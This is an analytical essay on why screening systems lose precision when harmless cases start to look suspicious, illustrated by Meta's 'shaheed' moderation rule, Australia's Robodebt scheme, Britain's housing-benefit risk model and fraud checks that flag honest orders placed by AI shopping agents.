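The hashtag was never a useful sign of support for the armed group, because people often used it to refer to the mosque. The clashes made blocking it much more harmful, because they gave people an urgent reason to use it. But a check of recent posts would probably have exposed the problem even in a month without clashes. BSR recommended that Meta's full-time staff approve any term that outsourced workers want to block, and that Meta check the quality of new entries.

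### BSR's findings on the Arabic classifier

Meta also relied on classifiers, programs that score each post for how likely it is to break a rule. In May 2021 it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR found that Meta's systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more posts in Arabic than in Hebrew, relative to the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. It more often left up posts that broke its rules when they were in Hebrew.

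BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because it is less common. The classifiers may also have learned mistakes from the human reviewers whose decisions they were trained on, since some of those reviewers probably didn't understand the dialect or its context. Meta did not always send posts to reviewers who knew the relevant dialect. On the busiest days reviewers faced up to ten times the usual number of cases, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them.

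Some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people broke the rules. Hamas is on Meta's list and also governs Gaza, so Palestinians had more occasion to discuss a listed organisation and more opportunity to break Meta's rules by doing so. BSR could identify wrongful removals, but it had no data on the share of Arabic or Hebrew posts in the area that broke the rules, so it could not calculate a false-positive rate for each language or determine the right rate of removal. It found no evidence that Meta intended to disadvantage Palestinians, but it concluded that Meta's policies and practices had done so.

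### Meta's case for the ban and the Board's answer

Meta defended the ban on grounds of safety and scale. Terrorist groups use "shaheed" to glorify people who die while killing others, and Meta argued that such posts could contribute to violence. Meta also has to judge an enormous number of posts, and it is hard to tell from a single post whether the writer means praise. A fixed rule is easier for moderators and software to apply consistently. The Board found no research showing that using the word causes violence, although it acknowledged individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom was linked to violent acts.

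Meta had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it put three options to the Board:

- keep the ban;
- allow the word when the post qualified for an exception, such as news reporting, and contained no other praise and no sign of violence;
- allow the word whenever the post contained no other praise and no sign of violence, without first deciding whether an exception applied.

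Meta told the Board that the option based on exceptions would be much harder to build. Moderators or software would have to work out the purpose of each post before doing anything else, which would require more human review and cause more errors.

The Board recommended a version of the last option, under which Meta would remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence. The signals are a picture of a weapon, a statement that someone intends to carry or use a weapon (or that others should), and a reference to an attack that Meta has formally listed. Meta had proposed six signals. The Board rejected military language and references to arson or looting as too broad, and left out calls for violence because another rule already banned them.

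The Board was asking for a second piece of evidence. In the invented Arabic example, "shaheed" appears in 80% of posts praising the militant and 30% of the others. Suppose that, among posts with the word, a weapon appears in half of those that praise him and 5% of the rest. Then 40% of the praising posts and 1.5% of the others have both features, and the combined likelihood ratio is about 27, ten times higher than for the word alone. But half of the praising posts that the ban would have caught no longer meet the test, though Meta could still remove some of them under other rules.

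The second piece of evidence helps only while it remains uncommon in harmless posts. News reports about a dead militant often show him with a gun, as Meta noted about the media in Pakistan. During a war, many harmless posts will refer to a listed attack. The Board therefore wanted the exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion to apply even to posts with a signal of violence. Meta would then have to make some of the difficult judgments about purpose that it had hoped to avoid, but only for the smaller number of posts that contain both "shaheed" and a signal of violence.

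A minority of the Board disagreed. Some would have kept the ban because terrorist groups use the word to recruit people. Others preferred to err on the side of safety because nobody had good data on the harm the word causes or the number of wrongful removals. That lack of data was equally a problem for the majority's position.

### What happened after the rule changed

Meta changed its policy to allow the word "shaheed" when a post contains no signal of violence and does not praise a listed person or organisation. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that after the change, the Board's data team measured a 19.5% rise in the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

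The 19.5% increase compares the number of all widely viewed posts containing the word, harmless or not, before and after the change, so it is not a false-positive rate. To calculate one, the team would have needed to know which posts were harmless and how many of them Meta had removed. Even if Meta would previously have removed every additional post, the old rule would have been removing about 16% of such posts (19.5 out of 119.5), and we still wouldn't know how many were harmful.

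Other causes could also have contributed to the rise. News events affect how often people use the word, and some users may have avoided it during the ban. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) describes how Dooz, a Palestinian local news outlet, wrote "the Greens" instead of "Hamas" and avoided the word "Palestine" to keep its posts online. If users returned to "shaheed" once it was safe, the rise would reflect less self-censorship as well as fewer removals. Still, one would expect a rise if the ban had been suppressing ordinary speech.

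### The lower thresholds of October 2023

While the Board was preparing its opinion, news organisations reported that Meta had made its automatic moderation stricter in the Middle East. *Oversight Board Issues First Expedited Decisions About Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023) confirmed that Meta had temporarily lowered the thresholds of several classifiers after the attacks of 7 October, including those for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. The Board's list of affected policies doesn't include the policy on dangerous organisations, which contained the "shaheed" rule, so the lower thresholds are not evidence about that rule.

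The percentages, which other outlets have repeated from the *Wall Street Journal*, are less certain. The Markup reports that Meta normally hid a comment when its system rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile, and lowered this threshold to 40% for parts of the Middle East. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* adds that Meta later lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. The *Journal* article, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023), opens by reporting that Meta tightened its filters a second time only in those territories.

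There is good evidence that Meta used a separate threshold for Palestinians, though it has not publicly confirmed the figure of 25%. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reports that the BBC obtained internal documents about tougher moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram, and that Meta confirmed the measure. Meta said it was responding to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories and had since reversed the change. However, Meta told the Board that its measures applied to Israel and Gaza in all languages, which doesn't suggest stricter treatment of Palestinians.

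A lower threshold can be reasonable when harm becomes more common, because a comment with a given score is then more likely to be harmful. If the scores were accurate probabilities before the war, a score of 80% meant odds of 4 to 1 that a comment was hostile, and a score of 40% meant odds of 2 to 3. Hostile comments would have to become six times as common relative to harmless ones for a comment scoring 40% to be as likely to be hostile as one scoring 80% was before the war. A threshold of 25% would require a twelvefold increase.

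Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold rise in comments, but a rise in the total does not by itself justify a lower threshold. If harmless comments increased just as fast, the odds that a given comment broke the rules stayed the same, and the lower threshold hid more harmless comments. If grief and anger also made harmless comments look more hostile, their scores were too high and Meta had reason to raise the threshold. Meta may have been willing to accept more mistakes in an emergency. The Board acknowledged that the change would catch more violations but also make wrongful removals more likely.

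One such removal led to the decision *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023). In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. A classifier removed it for graphic violence, and Meta's software rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. However, the software rejected the appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level", so the video might have exceeded the old threshold too. The Board also observed that people post more graphic material during wars to document abuses. This makes graphic violence, which the classifier is meant to detect, more common among harmless posts. Meta had still not restored its thresholds by 11 December.

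The Markup found signs of a similar problem in an experiment on Instagram. Its reporters used test accounts to post photographs of tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings, none of them showing casualties or people in distress. Within a week, only six of the 19 had appeared under the hashtag the reporters created, compared with more than 95% of other posts. The test was small and the hashtag pages were erratic, so it doesn't prove that a classifier was reacting to images of war. Meta declined to explain the difference.

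### Meta's move to AI moderation

In 2026 Meta began replacing much of its human review with systems built on large language models. A model that reads a whole post could in principle distinguish a complaint about a road from praise of the man it is named after, which a rule about one word cannot do. In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. It said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online and could adapt to regional code words and slang. In one early test, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still decide appeals against disabled accounts.

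By the summer, Meta had told Axios that AI already did half of its content review (cited in Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the share would exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (cited in The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

Meta has also begun to publish its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% and 92% for the middle of 2026. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also stated in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. Because nearly all content is harmless,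 this figure is close to a false-positive rate, and it sounds far more reassuring than one mistake in ten removals.

Neither figure shows how the systems treat a particular word or dialect. Suppose that posts containing "shaheed" made up 1% of removals and that only a fifth of those removals were correct. Overall precision could still be 91% if just under 92% of all other removals were correct. The Board had warned in its opinion that a system can do well on average and badly on such a subcategory. It asked Meta for results comparable across languages or regions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removals in several languages and that Meta combines the results into a global estimate.

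In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the new systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that they also said some teams had shrunk by half and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations.

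Both accounts could be right, because results can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. The employees gave examples and impressions, not error rates, so their account doesn't show how common the problem is. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. If those reviewers misread Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected some reviewers did in 2021, a system that made the same mistakes would pass this test.

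## Benefit-fraud screening in Australia and Britain

An operator can make a warning sign more common among harmless cases by deciding to check more people. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's government took a sign that had prompted staff to look into selected benefit claims, applied it to hundreds of thousands of people and treated it as proof that they owed money (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). In Britain, the share of correct flags from a model for checking housing-benefit claims nearly halved between the pilot and live use, but the published figures don't show why.

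### From a prompt to a proof

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office, but did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. For years the department checked the two sets of records for mismatches.

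According to the Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

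Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 for each year, 14 times as many as before. It sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not, or if they confirmed the tax office's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. Any apparent overpayment became a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

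After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week, opening as many cases in a week as it used to open in a year. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, presented this as an achievement. His press release that November, quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, was titled "New technology helps raise [AUD]4.5 million in welfare debts a day."

### Why honest declarations looked false

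Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she receives benefits and truthfully declares no earnings. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each, including the 13 in which she had no work. Each of her 13 truthful declarations then looks A$500 too low, and she appears to have hidden A$6,500.

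The debt depends on the benefit rules. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), she would seem to have been overpaid A$200 each fortnight. Her debt would be A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported that the job lasted only half the year, the software would have assigned A$1,000 of income to each fortnight she worked and none afterwards, and no debt would have arisen.

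She can be compared with three other people whose employers also reported A$13,000 for the whole year:

| | Actual earnings | Fortnights on benefit | Declared per fortnight on benefit | Assigned by averaging | Income apparently hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, steady part-time job | A$500 in all 26 fortnights | 26 | A$500 | A$500 | None |
| Honest, half-year job | A$1,000 in 13 fortnights | 13 | Nothing | A$500 | A$6,500 |
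| Honest, seasonal job | A$3,250 in 4 fortnights | 22 | Nothing | A$500 | A$11,000 |
| Dishonest, steady part-time job | A$500 in all 26 fortnights | 13 | Nothing | A$500 | A$6,500 |

The honest worker with the half-year job and the dishonest one have identical records, so nobody can tell them apart from the annual total. The seasonal worker looks worse than the person who cheated, despite doing nothing wrong. Even a large mismatch is therefore weak evidence until somebody finds out when the money was earned. The officers had been doing this by asking employers for pay records.

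Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but they are not typical claimants of a benefit meant to help when earnings fall. People tend to claim it in fortnights when they earn less than their average for the year, which is when averaging makes an honest declaration look too low. Justice Bernard Murphy said in 2021, when he approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme, that it should have been "obvious" to the government that many recipients had no stable income, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

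### What widening the screen did

The benign shift in 2015 happened because the department decided to act on mismatches among a much larger group of people, many of whom had innocent reasons for them. Officers had previously passed over most of these people's files because other files looked more promising. People's earnings had not suddenly become less regular that year.

The Commission thought the planners had inferred from the hundreds of thousands of mismatches that there was a lot of money to recover. The planners had overlooked that a mismatch was not necessarily an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

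Suppose, using invented rates, that 60% of the 20,000 most suspicious files involve a real overpayment, but only 15% of the other 269,000 do. The old reviews would find 12,000 overpayments and raise 8,000 false alarms. Acting on all 289,000 files would find about 52,000 overpayments, more than four times as many, but false alarms would rise about thirtyfold, to 237,000. Precision would fall from 60% to 18%. A department that had reviewed only the most suspicious files would have had no reason to expect this from its own results.

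Robodebt isn't a pure example of a benign shift, because the department also changed the detector. Officers no longer made enquiries, and the burden of proof moved to the recipient. The department now raised a debt when there was a mismatch and the recipient gave no acceptable explanation. Like the signs of violence that the Oversight Board wanted alongside the word "shaheed", the second condition could help only if innocent people seldom met it. Many innocent people did meet it, because they failed to explain a mismatch.

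In the department's pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The letters went to the addresses on file, but some of the earnings were up to five years old, and people had moved or stopped checking their online accounts. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Other recipients logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

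The department soon had evidence of the problem. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing wrong debts. News organisations were reporting individual cases, including a young man's suicide. The department had matched records for years, but it had never before acted on so many mismatches or accepted them as proof. Ministers nonetheless maintained that the system had not changed. The scheme continued until November 2019, although the Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017.

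### The court cases and the number of people affected

The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so an average could not establish a debt even when it was correct. The Department of Social Services' own lawyers had raised this concern in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, took the government to the Federal Court in a test case that Austaxpolicy describes. The court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging.

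In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second settlement, gives the fullest count of the people affected. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued even though a tribunal that heard benefit appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging. The tribunal's decisions covered only people who appealed, so they were not a random audit sample, but repeated rulings against the same method were a good reason to check other cases.

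The figure of 433,000 is not a count of false alarms. The settlement has a separate category for people whose debt was at least as large as the amount the government had recovered when it was recalculated from better income information. These people had been overpaid, and averaging had correctly flagged them, although it was not legally sufficient to prove the debt.

The first settlement paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two members of the class action applied to appeal against the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed on a new settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in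 legal and administrative costs. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

People who had repaid money towards an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving a loss, or apply for an individual assessment, which could pay more. Beach expected the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the appeal has since gone to court over its share.

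The Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An expert who saw the averaging rule could have found its main flaw using the arithmetic above. The Commission also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from compliance programmes, which would have exposed the assumption that mismatches meant debts.

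### The British housing-benefit model

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent. Councils run it for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which gives each claim a monthly risk score and pays councils to review the highest-scoring claims. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) lists age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy among the score's features.

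A flag leads to a review, not directly to a debt as in Robodebt. Council staff ask the claimant for evidence and then leave the benefit alone, change it or stop it. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, explains that the model estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. It doesn't predict fraud specifically, although the Guardian's headline mentions fraud. A claimant may have forgotten to report a change, or may be receiving too little. For this model, a harmful case is a claim for which the council is paying the wrong amount.

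In 2019, 16 councils tried out the reviews. They changed the benefit in 64% of the high-risk cases they reviewed and 22% of the medium-risk ones. The DWP called the model "a good predictor" and extended the reviews to other councils. Results in live use were much worse. The Guardian reported figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom-of-information law. They showed that councils were paying the wrong amount in 37% of the cases they reviewed in 2020-21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after. More than 200,000 people had gone through reviews that found nothing wrong, at a cost of about £4.4 million in officials' time. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) called the algorithm "underperforming".

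The DWP told the Guardian that it could not comment because a general election was approaching. Its figures for 2021-22, the year with the lowest precision, suggest that the reviews still saved £2.71 for every pound spent. The programme can therefore be worth the money to the government even when most of its flags are wrong, although this calculation leaves out the time claimants lose and the worry it causes them.

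### Four explanations for the fall

Precision also depends on who is claiming, which claims councils review and how they review them, so precision alone does not show that the model had stopped working.

One possibility is that a smaller share of claims were wrong (a prevalence shift). The odds that a flagged claim was wrong fell from 1.8 to 1 in the pilot to about 0.6 to 1 in live use. If the model's likelihood ratio stayed the same, the odds that any given claim was wrong must also have fallen by two-thirds. The overpayment figures suggest a smaller fall. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Debt Recoveries statistics*, councils identified £599 million of overpaid benefit in the year to March 2020 and £380 million in the next, a drop of 37%. Part of that drop may be due to less checking, because many councils moved staff to other work during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The number of claims was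 also falling, which would reduce the total even if the same share were wrong.

Another is a benign shift, in which more correct claims received high scores. DWP's *Housing Benefit Debt Recovery statistics* says that since the end of 2018, most new working-age claimants have received help with rent through a different benefit, Universal Credit. People in supported accommodation, such as housing with care, can remain on Housing Benefit, so they probably make up a growing share of its claimants. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, acknowledges that these claims score high because they are large and two to three times as likely to end. But a claim that is likely to end is not necessarily wrong today, and if the council already hears promptly when a tenant moves out, a review is unlikely to find anything. These claims remain a large part of the review work. In *Housing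 Benefit*, the minister Timms (2026) told Parliament that Birmingham had reviewed 14,000 of them in 2024-25, equal to 15% of all its Housing Benefit claims.

Reviews can also make high scores more common among correct claims. When a council corrects a claim, the claimant's age, family and tenancy stay the same, so the score can stay high even though the award is now right. The DWP confirmed that the model ignores recent reviews, though it allowed councils to skip claims they had checked within the past year. Corrected claims that kept high scores could have held precision down in later years, but they are a weaker explanation for the initial fall, because precision was already 37% in the first year of live use.

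Councils may also have chosen cases differently in the pilot. In live use, they had to review their share of the 200,000 highest-scoring claims in the country, and to move on to the next highest if they ran short. If the pilot concentrated on claims nearer the top of the ranking, its precision would have been higher even with the same claimants and model. Suppose 36% of the live reviews were like the pilot's high-risk cases and the rest were like its medium-risk cases. Precision would then be 37% (0.36 × 64% + 0.64 × 22%), which matches the figure for two of the three years.

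The councils also differed. Participation was voluntary at first, and DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) records that 239 councils took part in 2021-22. But DWP's *A4/2023* (2023) notes that participation became compulsory from the third year, 2022-23, and precision was then the same as in the first year. The choice of councils is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Finally, the reviews may have measured something different. In the pilot, most councils sent claimants a form by post. The DWP's guidance lets councils count a review as successful if the claimant doesn't reply and the council then stops the benefit. A review can therefore record a correct claim as wrong, much as failing to reply could lead to a debt under Robodebt. If more claimants failed to reply in the pilot, its 64% figure was too high. Hurried reviews would have the opposite effect, because staff who miss errors record wrong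 claims as correct.

Precision fell sharply between the pilot and the first live year and then barely moved. Claimants moving gradually to Universal Credit would probably have caused a slower decline, and a temporary effect of the pandemic should have faded by 2022-23. The pattern fits a lasting difference between the pilot and the live programme in how councils chose or reviewed cases, but this is an inference from only four percentages, and several causes may have acted together.

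### The data that would separate them

The DWP could distinguish most of these explanations by taking a random sample of claims, whatever their scores, during the pilot and another in live use, and reviewing both in the same way. It would also need each claim's score, so that it could apply the pilot's cut-off for high risk to both samples.

| Explanation | Share of all claims found to be wrong | Share of correct claims above the pilot's cut-off | Precision above the pilot's cut-off |
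|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims are wrong | Falls | Same | Falls |
| More correct claims score high | Same | Rises | Falls |
| Councils review lower-scoring claims | Same | Same | Same |
| Reviewers miss more errors | Falls | About the same | Falls |

The DWP could not use the sample alone to distinguish a real fall in errors from poorer reviewing, because staff would find fewer wrong claims either way. It would need a second, more thorough check of some claims that councils had passed as correct. It should also keep separate counts of claims that ended because nobody replied and claims in which staff found an actual change. Statistical tests could then show whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

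The pilot's high-risk and medium-risk results cannot replace such a sample, because they don't show how often an ordinary claim was wrong. The DWP has compared another model, which screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, with a randomised control group. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department found the model around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk.

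The selection of Housing Benefit claims for review has continued to change. According to Cheshire East Council's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, the DWP has asked the council to review all standard claims in 2026-27 from people of pension age who don't receive Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. Precision in these reviews could differ from both the pilot's 64% and the later 37% simply because the council is checking a different group of people.

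## Online fraud checks when customers shop through AI agents

Online shops and payment companies have long treated automated behaviour as a sign of fraud. This was good evidence because thieves often used software, while honest customers did their own clicking and typing. But customers can now ask an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, to shop for them, so some honest orders look automated too. Unlike in the Robodebt case, where a government department screened more people, the change here is in how customers shop.

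### Why automation looked like fraud

Thieves who buy lists of stolen card numbers use bots, programs that operate websites automatically, to find out which cards still work, since trying thousands by hand would take too long. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes bots that don't need a list and instead try combinations of digits until they find a valid card. Other bots buy up limited-edition goods or abuse promotional prices. "Bots are bad" has long been the working assumption of online commerce, according to PYMNTS's *Spreedly Sees Good Bots Becoming an Agentic Commerce Channel* (2026).

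Bots are common across the web, and most are harmless. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites estimates that bots produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that up to 37% of bot traffic was malicious. Many harmless bots do useful work, such as indexing pages for search engines, but they don't buy anything. Automation was therefore much stronger evidence of fraud at the checkout than elsewhere on a website.

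Websites first tried to stop bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. As bots improved, security companies began to measure how visitors behaved (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent*). People move the mouse along an uneven path and type with an irregular rhythm. A simple script may jump straight to a button or fill in a form within milliseconds.

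Shops also collect a device fingerprint, a combination of details a browser reveals about the computer, such as its fonts, screen size and time zone. The fingerprint can identify a machine previously used for fraud. It can also expose a mismatch, such as a clock set to one country's time on a computer that connects from another.

Riskified, which sells fraud checks to shops, divides the evidence into three kinds in *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data*. Customer data, such as a name and address, help show whether the shop has seen this person before. Order data show whether the goods would appeal to a thief. Interaction data, which include location, connection, device and behaviour, help show whether the visitor acts like a typical customer. Agents mainly disrupt the interaction data.

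### How an agent shops

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy black running shoes for under $100. The agent's software opens a browser and gives the language model the page's code or a screenshot. The model outputs an instruction, such as typing "running shoes" in the search box, and an automation tool carries it out. The software then gives the model the new page, and this repeats until the agent has placed the order. The browser may run on the customer's own computer or in the agent company's data centre. If it runs in a data centre, the fingerprint describes a machine there instead of the customer's computer.

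To measure what a website can observe, Wang and colleagues built a test site for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each and had 56 undergraduates do the same tasks. Every agent's pointer jumped to each target just before the click instead of moving there continuously. ChatGPT Agent and two others pasted their text, while Claude normally filled a whole field at once. The other three typed key by key, with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly.

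A classifier trained on this behaviour could tell the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.999. Using device fingerprints alone gave a score of 0.82, partly because three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac.

The behavioural differences depended heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding device fingerprints raised it above 0.93. But the locally run agents all ran on a few of the researchers' computers, while the students used their own, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those few computers. Agents visiting a shop would run on millions of different machines.

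Some agents don't use the shop's website. Stripe, a payment company, and OpenAI developed a protocol that lets an agent send an order directly to the shop's systems. Sadanani's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* describes Stripe's payment token, which lets the agent start a payment with the buyer's permission and preferred payment method without revealing the card details. Such an order doesn't include the mouse movements, browser fingerprints, battery level and window size that fraud checks had used until then.

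### The effect of a small number of agents

AI agents still account for only 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, according to research by the consultancy Bain in a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping* (2026). But fraud is also rare, so even this share could ruin a rule that flags every automated order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a shop's 100,000 orders are fraudulent and that bots place 100 of those. Another 20 orders look automated but are honest. The rule flags these 120 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent, so its precision is 83%. Then honest customers start placing 400 of their orders through agents. The rule flags those too, for a total of 520, and its precision falls to 19%. If agents placed 4% of all orders instead of 0.4%, precision would be about 2%.

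The likelihood ratio falls from about 2,500 to 119 and then to 12. Even at 119, most flags are wrong because fraud in this shop is rare, as were the break-ins that Axelsson studied.

Traffic from shopping agents is growing quickly. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic. Visa (2025) cites a 4,700% rise in AI-driven visits to American retail sites over a year. These figures count visits, many of which don't end in a purchase, and AI-driven visits can include people who followed a chatbot's link and then shopped for themselves.

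### The Munich study

Choudhary and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, tested how a detector with only the labels "human" and "bot" classifies AI agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a popular automation tool. The ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in and scrolling, but not buying anything. The human sessions came from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. Because reliably labelled recordings of real bots are hard to obtain, the researchers simulated 5,000 bot sessions. Some had no mouse or keyboard activity, some had crude mouse movements, and some imitated people.

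They trained four detectors on human and bot sessions and then applied them to the agents.

| Detector | Agents labelled "human" | Agents labelled "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (a simple neural network) | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| SAINT (a neural network designed for tables of data) | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another) | 0% | 100% |

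Choudhary and colleagues wanted to detect agents, so they count an agent labelled "human" as a failure. A shop that wants to sell to people who use agents would worry more about the last column. If it used XGBoost, the best detector by the researchers' measure, and declined every order from a visitor labelled "bot", it would turn away every agent. XGBoost labelled them all as bots because they lacked scrolling and mouse signals, and it had not learned anything specific to agents.

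The researchers then trained models with a third label, "agent". Across 30 training runs with three kinds of model, the models labeled every agent session in the test data correctly. Two features were enough to identify the agents: how often the mouse produced movement signals and how much the length of clicks varied. Playwright doesn't generate the stream of small signals that comes from a physical mouse, and its clicks are nearly uniform in length. The third label therefore identifies the automation tool, not the AI or its purpose, so a thief's program that used Playwright might receive it too.

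People solving CAPTCHAs don't type or scroll, so the models could have separated agents from humans by the task alone. To check this, the researchers removed the features that depend on typing and scrolling, and the models still recognised every agent. This is good evidence that Playwright sessions differ from human ones. But the study covers only one language model and one tool, and an agent that controls the mouse through the computer's operating system might look different.

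It is less certain how well agents can be separated from bots, because the researchers simulated the bots. Some of the bots represented scripts written with Puppeteer, a tool similar to Playwright. The researchers gave many of these bots sudden pointer jumps before clicks, which they never found in the real agent sessions. Yet they expect real Puppeteer sessions to resemble their agents, because Puppeteer and Playwright control the browser in the same way. Real bots may therefore be much harder to tell from agents than the simulated ones were.

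The researchers say that the 39.1% and 34.5% figures don't depend on the simulation, since the human and agent sessions were real. But the detectors learned to recognize bots from the simulated sessions, so different bots could have produced different figures.

### Evidence from payment history

One replacement for the lost signals is evidence that doesn't depend on how the customer uses a website. Stripe handles payments for many businesses, so it has often seen a customer's card before even if the shop hasn't. Sadanani says Stripe uses this history to judge agents' orders. Stripe's tokens also carry estimates of particular risks, such as a stolen card or a thief testing card numbers, according to *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026). Krauss quotes a manager at Ashley, a retailer that had an elaborate set of fraud rules, as concluding that rules were "not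 going to be sufficient" for agents' orders.

An honest customer has the same payment history whether she shops herself or through an agent, so that history should keep most of its value as evidence as more people use agents. It is less useful for new customers, who have none, and a thief using a stolen card benefits from the cardholder's good record until someone notices the theft.

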